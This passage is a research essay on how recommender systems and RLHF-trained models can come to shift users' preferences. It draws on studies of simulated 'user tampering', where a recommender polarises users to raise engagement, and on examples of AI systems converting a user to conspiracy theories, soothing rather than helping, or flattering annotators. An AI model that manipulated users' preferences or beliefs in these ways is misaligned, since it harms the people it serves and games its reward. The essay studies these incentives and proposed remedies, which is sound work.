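The X user's case is the hardest to judge. They chose which accounts to follow, can unfollow them, and can compare the algorithmic tab with the chronological one. But they chose from a selection that favoured activists, and may have thought it fairly represented what people were discussing. Whether that misled them depends partly on whether the posts were accurate, which we can't tell from the feed's ranking. Some preference changes are clearly legitimate and others clearly aren't, but legitimacy probably comes in degrees, as the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues manipulation does.

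### Good changes that a strict test would block

Applying the strictest test to everyone would also cause harm. Ashton and Franklin count it as a bad outcome if a recommender prevents someone from acquiring a preference they want to have. A system that kept basing its recommendations on the quitter's betting history would do this, as would one that kept showing cookery to a viewer who was ready for something else. Preferences can also look stable because of a system's influence. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting someone's meals by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

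People also change their minds without a recommender's influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 such choices. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them hard to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

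On average, participants changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight that person gave to different features was changing. About a third of participants (147) were relatively steady in both their answers and their weights, and came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Another 153 were unsteady in both. The models that the researchers trained on individuals' choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one.

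Some of these changes may be moral progress. A person who starts by weighing eight features and ends by concentrating on two may have worked out what matters, in which case an AI should follow the later answers. But if they were getting tired, the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues argue that a record of choices can't show which happened, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and many others dropped out before the third session, so the percentages may not carry over to real choices or to tastes in video.

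The result still matters for every test that relies on asking people what they endorse. If people's answers to the same moral question differ within two weeks when nobody is trying to change them, one survey response is weak evidence of a settled meta-preference. A system that treated the first answer as authentic would sometimes preserve a mistake and block its correction. Repeating the question and asking for reasons would help to distinguish a considered change from one caused by tiredness, though a persuasive system could also supply those reasons.

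## A recommender penalised for shifting its users' preferences

Asking people what they endorse takes time and often gives unstable answers. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to design training scores that discourage recommenders from shifting users' preferences. They were responding to a hypothesis about what training for engagement does without intervention.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximises clicks can look for items people like, but can do better by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm would learn to make users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

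In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quoted the passage and asked for evidence. zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did, reasoning that any gain from making someone more predictable would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want to click.

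A commenter offered a simpler explanation. Extreme posts get clicks today, so the algorithm shows them, and people become more extreme as a side effect. One way to choose between the explanations is to ask whether training would have produced the same algorithm if extreme posts did not make anyone more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, in which case Russell's explanation isn't needed.

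### Tampering with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguished three properties of an incentive that people in this debate conflate. An incentive to change users is present if changing them would raise the system's score. It is revealed if training would uncover it, given enough data and capacity, and pursued if the system acts on it. Training should never reveal the incentive to a myopic system, because changing a user raises the score only later.

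Krueger and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail. In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gives half a point more in the current round. A program trained only on the current reward should therefore defect forever and get −0.5 a round, although it would get 0 by cooperating forever. Programs usually did defect under ordinary training. But cooperation often appeared when the researchers trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured long-run results, which no copy had been trained on. A company that tests several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the one with the best retention may be selecting for long-run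 results in a similar way.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender and assumed that its users grow more interested in any topic they see. Adding the copying step made the users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated something closer to Russell's example. They call it "user tampering" when a system changes a user's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. Their criterion, which resembles the forum commenter's, is that a trained system exploits tampering if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

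In the simulation, the recommender offers a user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Some research has found that exposure to the other side can harden people's views, so each opposing post makes the simulated user more likely to click posts from their own side. Thirty left-wing posts would earn an average of 12 clicks if the user never changed. If eight right-wing posts raised the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to 60% (an invented figure), showing those eight and then 22 left-wing posts would earn an average of 0.8 + 13.2 = 14 clicks.

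The trained recommender learned this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the opposite side, and the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It did not do this to the centrist, whom it had no way to polarise. Training produced this tampering even though a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten posts and then sticking with the most successful source.

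In both simulations, the researchers specified how users would react, so the results show what training can exploit but not whether real users react in those ways. Sparr (2022) ran a follow-up simulation in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* and said it wasn't meant to prove that such tampering happens now.

Later evidence has not confirmed Russell's account of existing feeds. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe the evidence for these ideas as mixed. The experiments on X found that a feed can change opinions, but did not show that the changed opinions raised engagement. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, give the simpler explanation some mathematical support. They analyse a recommender that treats its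 users' tastes as fixed, although in the model those tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The more it repeats its best guess instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarise users, even though it does not plan to.

Long-horizon training already exists. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a large-scale recommender trained to raise the discounted total of a user's responses over a whole session. It beat conventionally trained versions on every offline estimate of that total. Training over a session can reward a recommender for gradually interesting a user in a topic, but a session is probably too short to reward shaping their tastes over months.

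### Three sets of preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, 2022) proposes that companies predict how a new feed would change users' preferences before launching it, and penalise changes that nobody has reason to trust.

They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list x. The item's value to the user is the dot product of the two:

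value = u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

In the experiments both lists describe a direction on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. A user whose preferences point to 130° gets a value of 1 from an item at 130°, 0.64 from one at 80° and −0.77 from one at 270°. Users pick items with probability

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β × u · x)

where β again describes how reliably people choose what they prefer.

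A company can see what its feed offered and what people picked, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network on these records. The network estimates a user's current preferences, the choice formula turns that estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the real picks. To forecast the effect of a new feed, they use the network to predict a pick, add that pick to the user's history and repeat. The network's estimates of simulated users' preferences were almost as good as estimates calculated with full knowledge of how those users change.

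The researchers did not try to define bad changes. Instead they named two courses that a person's preferences might take which they considered relatively safe. On the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. On the second, they develop as they would under a feed that picks items at random. The training objective, added up over the whole interaction, is

E_now − ν₁ × (E_now − E_initial) − ν₂ × (E_now − E_random)

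- E_now is the value of the items the user picks, judged by the preferences the user has at the time. This is the simulation's version of engagement.
- E_initial is the value of the same items judged by the user's initial preferences.
- E_random is their value judged by the preferences the user would have had by then under the random feed.
- ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

If both penalties have a strength of one third, the expression simplifies to the average of the three E terms. The experiments gave the three terms equal weight.

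The penalty therefore depends on whether someone's current picks would also have suited their initial preferences and those they would have had under a random feed, rather than directly on how far their preferences have moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opera clip is worth 0.9 to a viewer now, 0.1 by their initial preferences and 0.3 by their random-feed preferences, for a total of 1.3. A cookery clip worth 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 by the same three sets of preferences totals 2.0. The penalised recommender favours cookery, although the viewer would now much rather watch opera.

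### What the simulation found

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (E_now) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked its items. Those items had slightly negative value under the users' initial preferences. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

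The sum in the bottom row is the quantity that the penalised systems were trained to raise, so it is not an independent measure of welfare. A score of 16.05 against 6.33 mainly shows that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues consider the sum a better proxy for true value than any of its parts, which is reasonable if one doesn't know which set of preferences to trust.

The penalised long-horizon system produced 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one and 8% less than the ordinary myopic one. The researchers call the loss slight, but a company whose advertising revenue depends on how long users stay would probably disagree.

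Oddly, the same column shows that users of the penalised long-horizon system picked items worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. Their preferences had shifted despite the penalty, and the feed suited their old preferences better than their new ones.

The penalised myopic system beat the ordinary myopic one on every measure, including engagement. That would be an easy improvement if it held up with real users, but the researchers describe the penalised system's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

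Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users so that a recommender could gain by manipulating them. β is 4 for users whose preferences point to 270° and 1 for those at 80°. With an evenly mixed feed, the choice formula implies that a user at 270° gets an average value of about 0.86 per pick, against 0.45 for one at 80°, only because they choose more consistently. Users start near 130°. The random feed let them drift mostly towards 80°, while the long-horizon system drove them towards 270°. The researchers acknowledge that recommenders won't gain from manipulation in every real setting, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't estimate how much manipulation goes on.

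Following a theory from economics, the simulated users move towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, much as Aesop's fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. In forming these expectations, they exaggerate whatever is already common. If half the feed is of one kind and two other kinds make up a quarter each, they expect 80% of the first kind in future and 10% of each of the others. A feed can therefore shift their preferences just by showing them more of the same. Real people also change their minds because of arguments, friends and experience, which the simulation leaves out.

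A further test is more relevant to practice, because no company could train on perfect knowledge of its users. When the penalised system trained only on users simulated by the neural network, its true sum was 15.52, close to the original 16.05. The network overestimated the sum for the unpenalised system trained in the same way, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but still ranked the two systems correctly. A company could therefore use such a network to compare two feeds, but might wrongly approve a feed if it relied on a fixed pass mark.

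### Is a random feed a fair comparison?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with someone who could see and weigh everything available and had full control over how their preferences developed. Since nobody can supply data from such a person, they use the random feed instead, which at least removes the recommender's strategy.

A random feed still influences users. In the simulation, content is spread evenly around the circle, but real catalogues are uneven. If 30% of a service's uploads are gambling clips, a random feed is 30% gambling, and a drift towards gambling counts as natural. The catalogue also reflects earlier algorithms, since people post more of what a ranking rewards. Real users also would not keep using a random feed for long. Simulated users must pick something at every step, whereas a person without a recommender can search, ask a friend or close the app.

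Using initial preferences has the same problem as the Facebook experiments, because the app may already have changed the preferences of long-standing users. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to infer a person's earlier preferences from later choices and then simulate a different history, but the inference can't draw on anything that happened before the records begin.

These objections are serious if the comparison is used to determine what someone's preferences should have been, but they matter less if it only serves as a warning. The researchers suggest that a company investigate any feed whose predicted effects differ greatly from the safe courses, and a rough comparison may be enough for that. Putting the same comparison into the training objective is a much bigger step, because the system then acts on it before anyone reviews the case.

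### Welcome changes and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues admit that the penalty discourages changes that people want, because no list of safe courses will be complete and their method treats everything outside the list as potentially unsafe. They also say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static, and relying on initial preferences alone would produce one.

The worst case is the gambler who asks for help to stop. Betting clips score highly by that person's initial preferences, so the first comparison rewards the feed for continuing to show them. The person might also have kept gambling under a random feed, in which case the second comparison rewards showing the clips too. The framework allows a designer to add a third safe course based on the user's meta-preferences, but the new term would then be mainly responsible for separating good changes from bad ones.

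Ordinary life also changes what people want. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a dataset that follows 160 people's preferences for 13 weeks around planned life events. Its main test uses generated conversations spanning months, in which an event changes what the user wants. All 25 leading language models tested chose the user's old preference more often than random mistakes would explain. Systems that learn people's preferences already tend to lag behind changes in them, and a term that rewards keeping to initial preferences would add to the lag.

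### Whether real users could confirm the choice model

The method depends on the formula that links preferences to picks. Carroll and colleagues assume they know this formula, and argue that the problem is too hard to solve without some such assumption. When they tested a moderately wrong version, with different values of β, the estimates stayed fairly accurate, but larger errors made the results worse. They also found that a wrong formula predicted picks less accurately, so a company could check its formula against the picks users actually make.

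That check can't catch every error because, as Carroll and colleagues note, different beliefs about someone's preferences can imply the same picks. For example, someone who watches gambling clips compulsively can look the same as someone who enjoys them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, blame this reliance on revealed preference, more than any company's motives, for many people's regret about their time on platforms. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, add that a system may mistake people's irrational habits for their values and optimise for those habits. The E_initial penalty could therefore protect a user's old compulsions as well as their ideals. Carroll and colleagues concede that their "preferences" describe behaviour in the moment and do not capture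 long-term preferences well.

Researchers could still test parts of the model on real people. They could randomly assign users to a new feed, then compare the network's predictions with what those users pick and with what they say they want outside the app. *HorizonBench* suggests using its dataset to check models of preference change, so the dataset might help with the second comparison.

### Removing the incentive instead

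Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different remedy. They doubt that anyone can write down which preferences are desirable, so they would leave preferences out of the reward and prevent the system from getting more reward by changing them. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Preferences and political beliefs are their main examples.

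A recommendation can raise engagement along two routes. It can appeal to the user as they are, or it can change the user in a way that makes later recommendations more successful. Farquhar and colleagues keep the first route and cut the second when they calculate the score:

score of an action = expected reward from the action, with preferences developing as they would have after a default action

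They illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long path brings a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short path brings 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them in. With the new objective, the robot calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds that it is worth nothing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot uses the short path, but it has no reason to push them in itself.

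The same calculation would have stopped the hypothetical feed from pushing a new genre for 30 days to increase later viewing. The push cut viewing from 40 minutes a day to 30 until the viewer's tastes changed. If the score assumes that tastes never change, the push loses 10 minutes a day for all 180 days, or 1,800 minutes, instead of gaining 2,700.

This method is closer to the penalty than it first appears. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest using a random feed or the user's starting preferences as the default. In effect, they keep only one of the safe comparisons, drop E_now, and also calculate the user's clicks from the imagined preferences. The important difference is that their general method can start afresh from the user's actual preferences at each decision, so a viewer who comes to love opera, for whatever reason, then gets opera. The objective removes an incentive to change people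 without adding one to keep them the same, a distinction Krueger and colleagues had also drawn.

Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender to test what happens when the incentive to change users' preferences is removed. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to change them are unlikely to do damage. In their example, the content that most interests a user today would also radicalise them. The system would show it because it is interesting, and would radicalise the user without having any incentive to do so.

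The choice of remedy therefore depends partly on whether Russell's hypothesis is right. If feeds make people extreme because extreme people are more profitable later, removing that incentive should help a great deal. If extreme posts simply get more clicks today, removing it will do little, but the penalty can still discourage the drift because it applies whatever the cause. The evidence for Russell's mechanism in existing feeds is weak, which favours the penalty even though it handles welcome changes clumsily.

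The path-specific method is also hard to apply. No experiment can measure the quantity it needs, except for effects one step ahead, because nobody can give a user one feed while their preferences develop as if they had seen another. Designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar difficulty for an earlier proposal to score recommendations against a frozen model of the user's preferences. If someone becomes interested in politics independently, a system with an outdated model would keep withholding political posts. Updating the model requires a way to tell such changes from those the system caused.

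Neither remedy would help a viewer much if they had clicked on gambling clips from the first day and wished they hadn't, because both calculations would start from those clicks and treat them as what the viewer wanted.

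## Bob and the conspiracy feed: which preferences a training objective serves

Both remedies in the last section require a designer to choose whose judgement counts: the user at the start, the user after months of random recommendations, or the user as they are now. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues studied that choice in general, working out how the best-scoring system would behave under each of eight objectives a designer might pick. Each objective fails in some cases, either by rewarding influence people would object to or by prohibiting almost everything the system could do.

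### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some situation s and takes an action a, which leads to a new situation s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The goal of training is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function stays the same throughout.

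Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ. Their version of the process has five parts:

- the possible situations s
- the states of mind θ that the person could reach
- the system's possible actions a
- a transition rule P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), under which an action can change the person as well as the situation
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each state of mind

The state of mind includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates the system's actions. The researchers use "reward function" to mean whatever the best available learning method would infer from someone in that state. Taken literally, this very broad definition counts losing interest in breakfast right after eating it as a change of preference, though the researchers doubt that it should be called one.

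Each reward function scores every action, including those taken when the person is in another state of mind. For example, someone can object today to a feed they would enjoy next year.

Bob is the researchers' main example. He doesn't want his feed to show him conspiracy theories, and he wouldn't want it to even if he became a conspiracy theorist. At each step the feed can show him some or do nothing. Showing them converts him by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. Converted Bob always wants to see conspiracy theories, including at times when he has stopped believing them. The paper's appendix gives these rewards for an example with identical mathematics:

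| | Feed does nothing | Feed shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

### When converting Bob pays

Suppose that Bob rates each step as he is at that moment, which is how clicks and watch time work. He starts out unconverted.

| Steps counted | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
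| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H and always showing him conspiracy theories earns 100H − 200. In every row, mixed plans do worse than the better of the two. The second total is larger once H exceeds about 2.2, so converting him becomes the best plan at three steps. At thirty steps, converting him earns 2,800, compared with 300 for leaving him alone.

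The paper uses this kind of comparison to define influence. A policy π influences a person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | always do nothing)

so that their state of mind is likely to take a different course than it would without the system. An objective contains an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Scoring Bob's feed by his ratings at the time creates no such incentive over one or two steps, and creates one from three steps onwards. The definition ignores intention, so it includes side effects of pursuing a high score, and it covers welcome influence such as that of a good tutoring program.

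Converted Bob is delighted with the result, but original Bob would be appalled. If a single Bob judges all three steps, the totals are:

| | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob judges every step | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob judges every step | −300 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the lights of every state of mind the person could reach. In symbols, there is no π that maximises

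E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)]

for all θ at once. In such cases, even perfect knowledge of Bob's possible preferences doesn't tell the designer what the feed should do.

A defender of real-time ratings could argue that the feed should convert Bob if the numbers are right, since he ends up much more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding converted Bob's 100 to original Bob's −100 assumes that the two selves rate on a common scale, which was also a problem for Bykvist's account of welfare. Original Bob also can't protect himself by reporting −1,000 instead, because converted Bob could respond with a larger number, and the escalation would never end.

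They also give an example that doesn't rely on anyone's dislike of conspiracy theories. A person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The best-scoring system acts against the wishes of both selves only because the influenced self rates everything 20 points higher. This is the more damaging example for real-time ratings, since an app could raise its score in the same way by making its users more generous raters.

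The right answer may also depend on facts that the rewards and transitions don't capture. Diana is lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is moving, she wants the nudges. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. An objective that depends only on rewards and transitions can't treat them differently. A designer could add the missing facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant ones for a system as general as a social feed.

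### Long horizons, short horizons and clickbait

Converting Bob costs the feed 110 points at the first step, −100 instead of 10, and gains it 90 at each later step. Any one-off cost becomes negligible over enough steps, and Carroll and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. It applies where there are two states of mind, nothing happens by chance and the change is irreversible. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run, rated at the time. If, for some positive ε,

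r̄(after the change, by the new preferences) − r̄(best possible without the change, by the old preferences) > ε

then at every sufficiently long horizon the real-time objective contains an influence incentive. The proof works because the difference in total reward grows at least as fast as ε × H in the long run, while the cost of bringing about the change stays fixed. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, since he reverts when the feed stops, but the arithmetic is the same.

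The condition is easy to meet, since one extra minute of viewing a day from each new opera lover would be enough. But at that rate, making up an initial loss of 300 minutes would take 300 days, so "sufficiently long" could be very long. The theorem is also about the best possible policy, which real training may never reach.

Shortening the horizon isn't a reliable remedy, because it can favor clickbait. In the paper's example, people who trust a feed click on clickbait more than on ordinary news, then become disillusioned and get less out of everything the feed offers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 3 clicks to clickbait and 2 to news, while a disillusioned one gives 0 and 1 and never regains trust. Over one step, clickbait gets more clicks than news. Over three steps, starting with clickbait gets at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 clicks, while showing news twice and then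 clickbait gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. A system that makes a new three-step plan every day never reaches the last step of any plan, so it never shows the clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. The score then includes delayed damage, which discourages clickbait. But training can also find and reinforce influence that takes many steps and raises the score only later, so a longer horizon might produce a feed that makes its users addicted. The paper presents addiction only as a hypothetical case.

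An incentive to influence users can appear and then vanish as the horizon grows. In one hypothetical example, changing a person takes two steps, each of which loses 10 points. The changed person then yields 9 points, then 8, 7 and so on, while an unchanged person yields 1 point per step. Changing the person is impossible within one step, and over two to five steps it scores lower than leaving them unchanged. It is the best plan for horizons of six to fifteen steps, but scores lower again from sixteen. A company that lengthened its horizon from five steps to ten would create the incentive, and extending it to twenty would remove it. Real companies don't know how this incentive varies with the horizon for their own users.

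A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Many recommenders choose one item at a time but rank the candidates by a long-term prediction Q(s, a), such as how much longer the user will stay in the session if shown item a in context s. The system always picks the item with the highest Q, the company retrains Q on the results, and the cycle repeats. This is essentially policy iteration, a standard method for solving long-horizon problems. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough, the system converges on the best plan for the whole session, even though it never explicitly plans beyond the next item.

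Nobody knows how far this process goes in practice, because real predictions are noisy, audiences change, and companies filter and reorder the results. But the process does mean that a recommender trained to predict next month's retention shouldn't count as myopic just because it ranks one video at a time.

### Eight objectives

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues next ask who should judge the system's actions. In the table below, R(aₜ; θ) is the reward for the action at step t as judged from state of mind θ, and all totals are expected values. pₜ(θ) is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step t if the system did nothing.

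| Objective | What training maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | The person living through each moment judges it | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final | Σ R(aₜ; θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | Changing the person doesn't change the judge | Locks in whatever the person wanted at the start |
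| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ pₜ(θ) R(aₜ; θ) | Allows for the ways people change without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | R(aₜ; θₜ) for the present step alone | Future preferences can't add to the score | Shows clickbait, and can't plan ahead for good purposes |
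| Privileged | Σ R(aₜ; θ*), for one chosen θ* | Serves the correct preferences, if there are any | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| Unanimous ("ParetoUD") | No single total: every reachable self must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Needs no common scale and no favoured self | Often permits only doing nothing |

The penalised recommender in the last section combined versions of the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives, so they can be mixed. But choosing the weights for a mixture is another decision about whose judgement counts.

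The final objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people because it ignores the preferences of their earlier selves. If the feed shows Bob conspiracy theories once, he ends up converted and rates that step at 100, against 10 for doing nothing. A more ordinary example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food. An assistant trained for her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries because that works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel fine about it, an outcome that scores highly under the final objective.

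The initial objective would protect Alice's first request and Bob's original preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company collects his ratings, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If a friend talked him out of them, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him again, since the feed is still scored on his old ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new ratings every few months might not help, because if the feed has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same ratings again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient currently endorses could encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

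Scoring a system by a user's initial preferences can reward it for changing those preferences. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he is slightly disappointed and rates his situation at −1. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. By his initial preferences, drinking two units is perfect and scores 0. But Charlie now rates his situation at −5, because he is missing a higher target and worrying about it. The paper's other example of this problem is Parfit's would-be poet, whom an assistant could coax into a career he wants now and would hate later.

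The unanimous rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies if, for every reachable θ,

E[Σ R(aₜ; θ)] under the policy ≥ E[Σ R(aₜ; θ)] when always doing nothing

The system picks a qualifying policy for which every qualifying alternative that is better for one self is worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor disagree about which career is best, but all rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But it may not show Bob any conspiracy theories, because even one would leave original Bob 110 points worse off.

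The rule is very demanding, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A gambler who asks for help to stop might not get it if, while craving a bet, they would consider the help worse than no help. If no useful action meets the rule, the researchers suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

The unanimous rule can also be too lenient. It allows making Charlie anxious, because drinking two units instead of one brings him closer to the target of every self he might become. According to the paper's list of best policies, the rule even recommends this. Yet Charlie's score falls from −1 to −5. Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent example showed the same flaw in the idea that a change is good for someone whenever both selves prefer it. Each self compares the two outcomes by its own fixed standards, so the rule ignores how a person can end up worse off by acquiring standards that are harder to meet.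 Carroll and colleagues say that their formalism has no direct way to express preferences about how one's preferences change, and Charlie's case suggests that this is a serious gap.

### How well RLHF fits the final objective

Carroll and colleagues classify existing training methods by the objective each most resembles. Recommenders trained over long horizons are close to the real-time objective, because users engage according to their preferences at the time. They also claim that ordinary RLHF with paid annotators resembles the final objective.

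The comparison works well for persuasion within a single answer. If each word counts as one step, the annotator rates the answer only after the last step, when it has already affected them. This helps explain why an authoritative tone or hidden information can earn a high rating, and why models develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. A single answer is enough to win over an annotator, just as a single step is enough to convert Bob under the final objective.

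The researchers admit that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change. The change is mostly in the annotator's opinion of the answer, and it may last only minutes. The comparison also requires each annotator to return to the same state of mind before reading the next answer. The annotator usually isn't the person in the conversation, so training rewards the model for influencing annotators, and the formalism can't be used to determine whether that behavior carries over to users.

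A more basic difficulty is that the classification depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole turn in the conversation, the same training procedure is myopic, because the annotator rates one reply and later turns don't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues accept both readings and list standard RLHF under both objectives. The myopic reading is better for judging whether training rewards lasting changes in what people want, because no annotator's rating depends on how a user feels after six months. Myopic training can still cause such changes, as clickbait does, but it doesn't reward their later benefits.

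Neither reading fits if the reward model can't distinguish between its annotators' states of mind. It then learns a blend of the preferences of many people in different moods, which amounts to a privileged objective whose θ* nobody deliberately chose.

The final objective would be a much closer match if users rated entire conversations themselves. The rater would then be the person the conversation had influenced, and training could reinforce earlier turns for making a favourable rating at the end more likely. If users instead rated each message as it arrived, and training summed the ratings across the conversation, the result would resemble the real-time objective.

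### Constraining influence instead of choosing a self

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the unanimous rule would often recommend doing nothing. Their criticism is slightly too strong, since Taylor's case shows that the rule rejects inaction when all the selves agree on something better. But such agreement is probably rare over a whole feed. Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so a system should aim to improve a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. They propose five:

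- Inner coherence: conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values stays below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back with their final preferences, the person is not too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline, both at each step and in total.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences do not, on average, become less accurate.
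- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The limit on total influence, for example, is

Σ d(E[θₜ] with the system, E[θₜ] under the baseline) ≤ B

where d measures the distance between two sets of preferences and B is the total amount of influence allowed. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch. They report no experiment, and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for later work.

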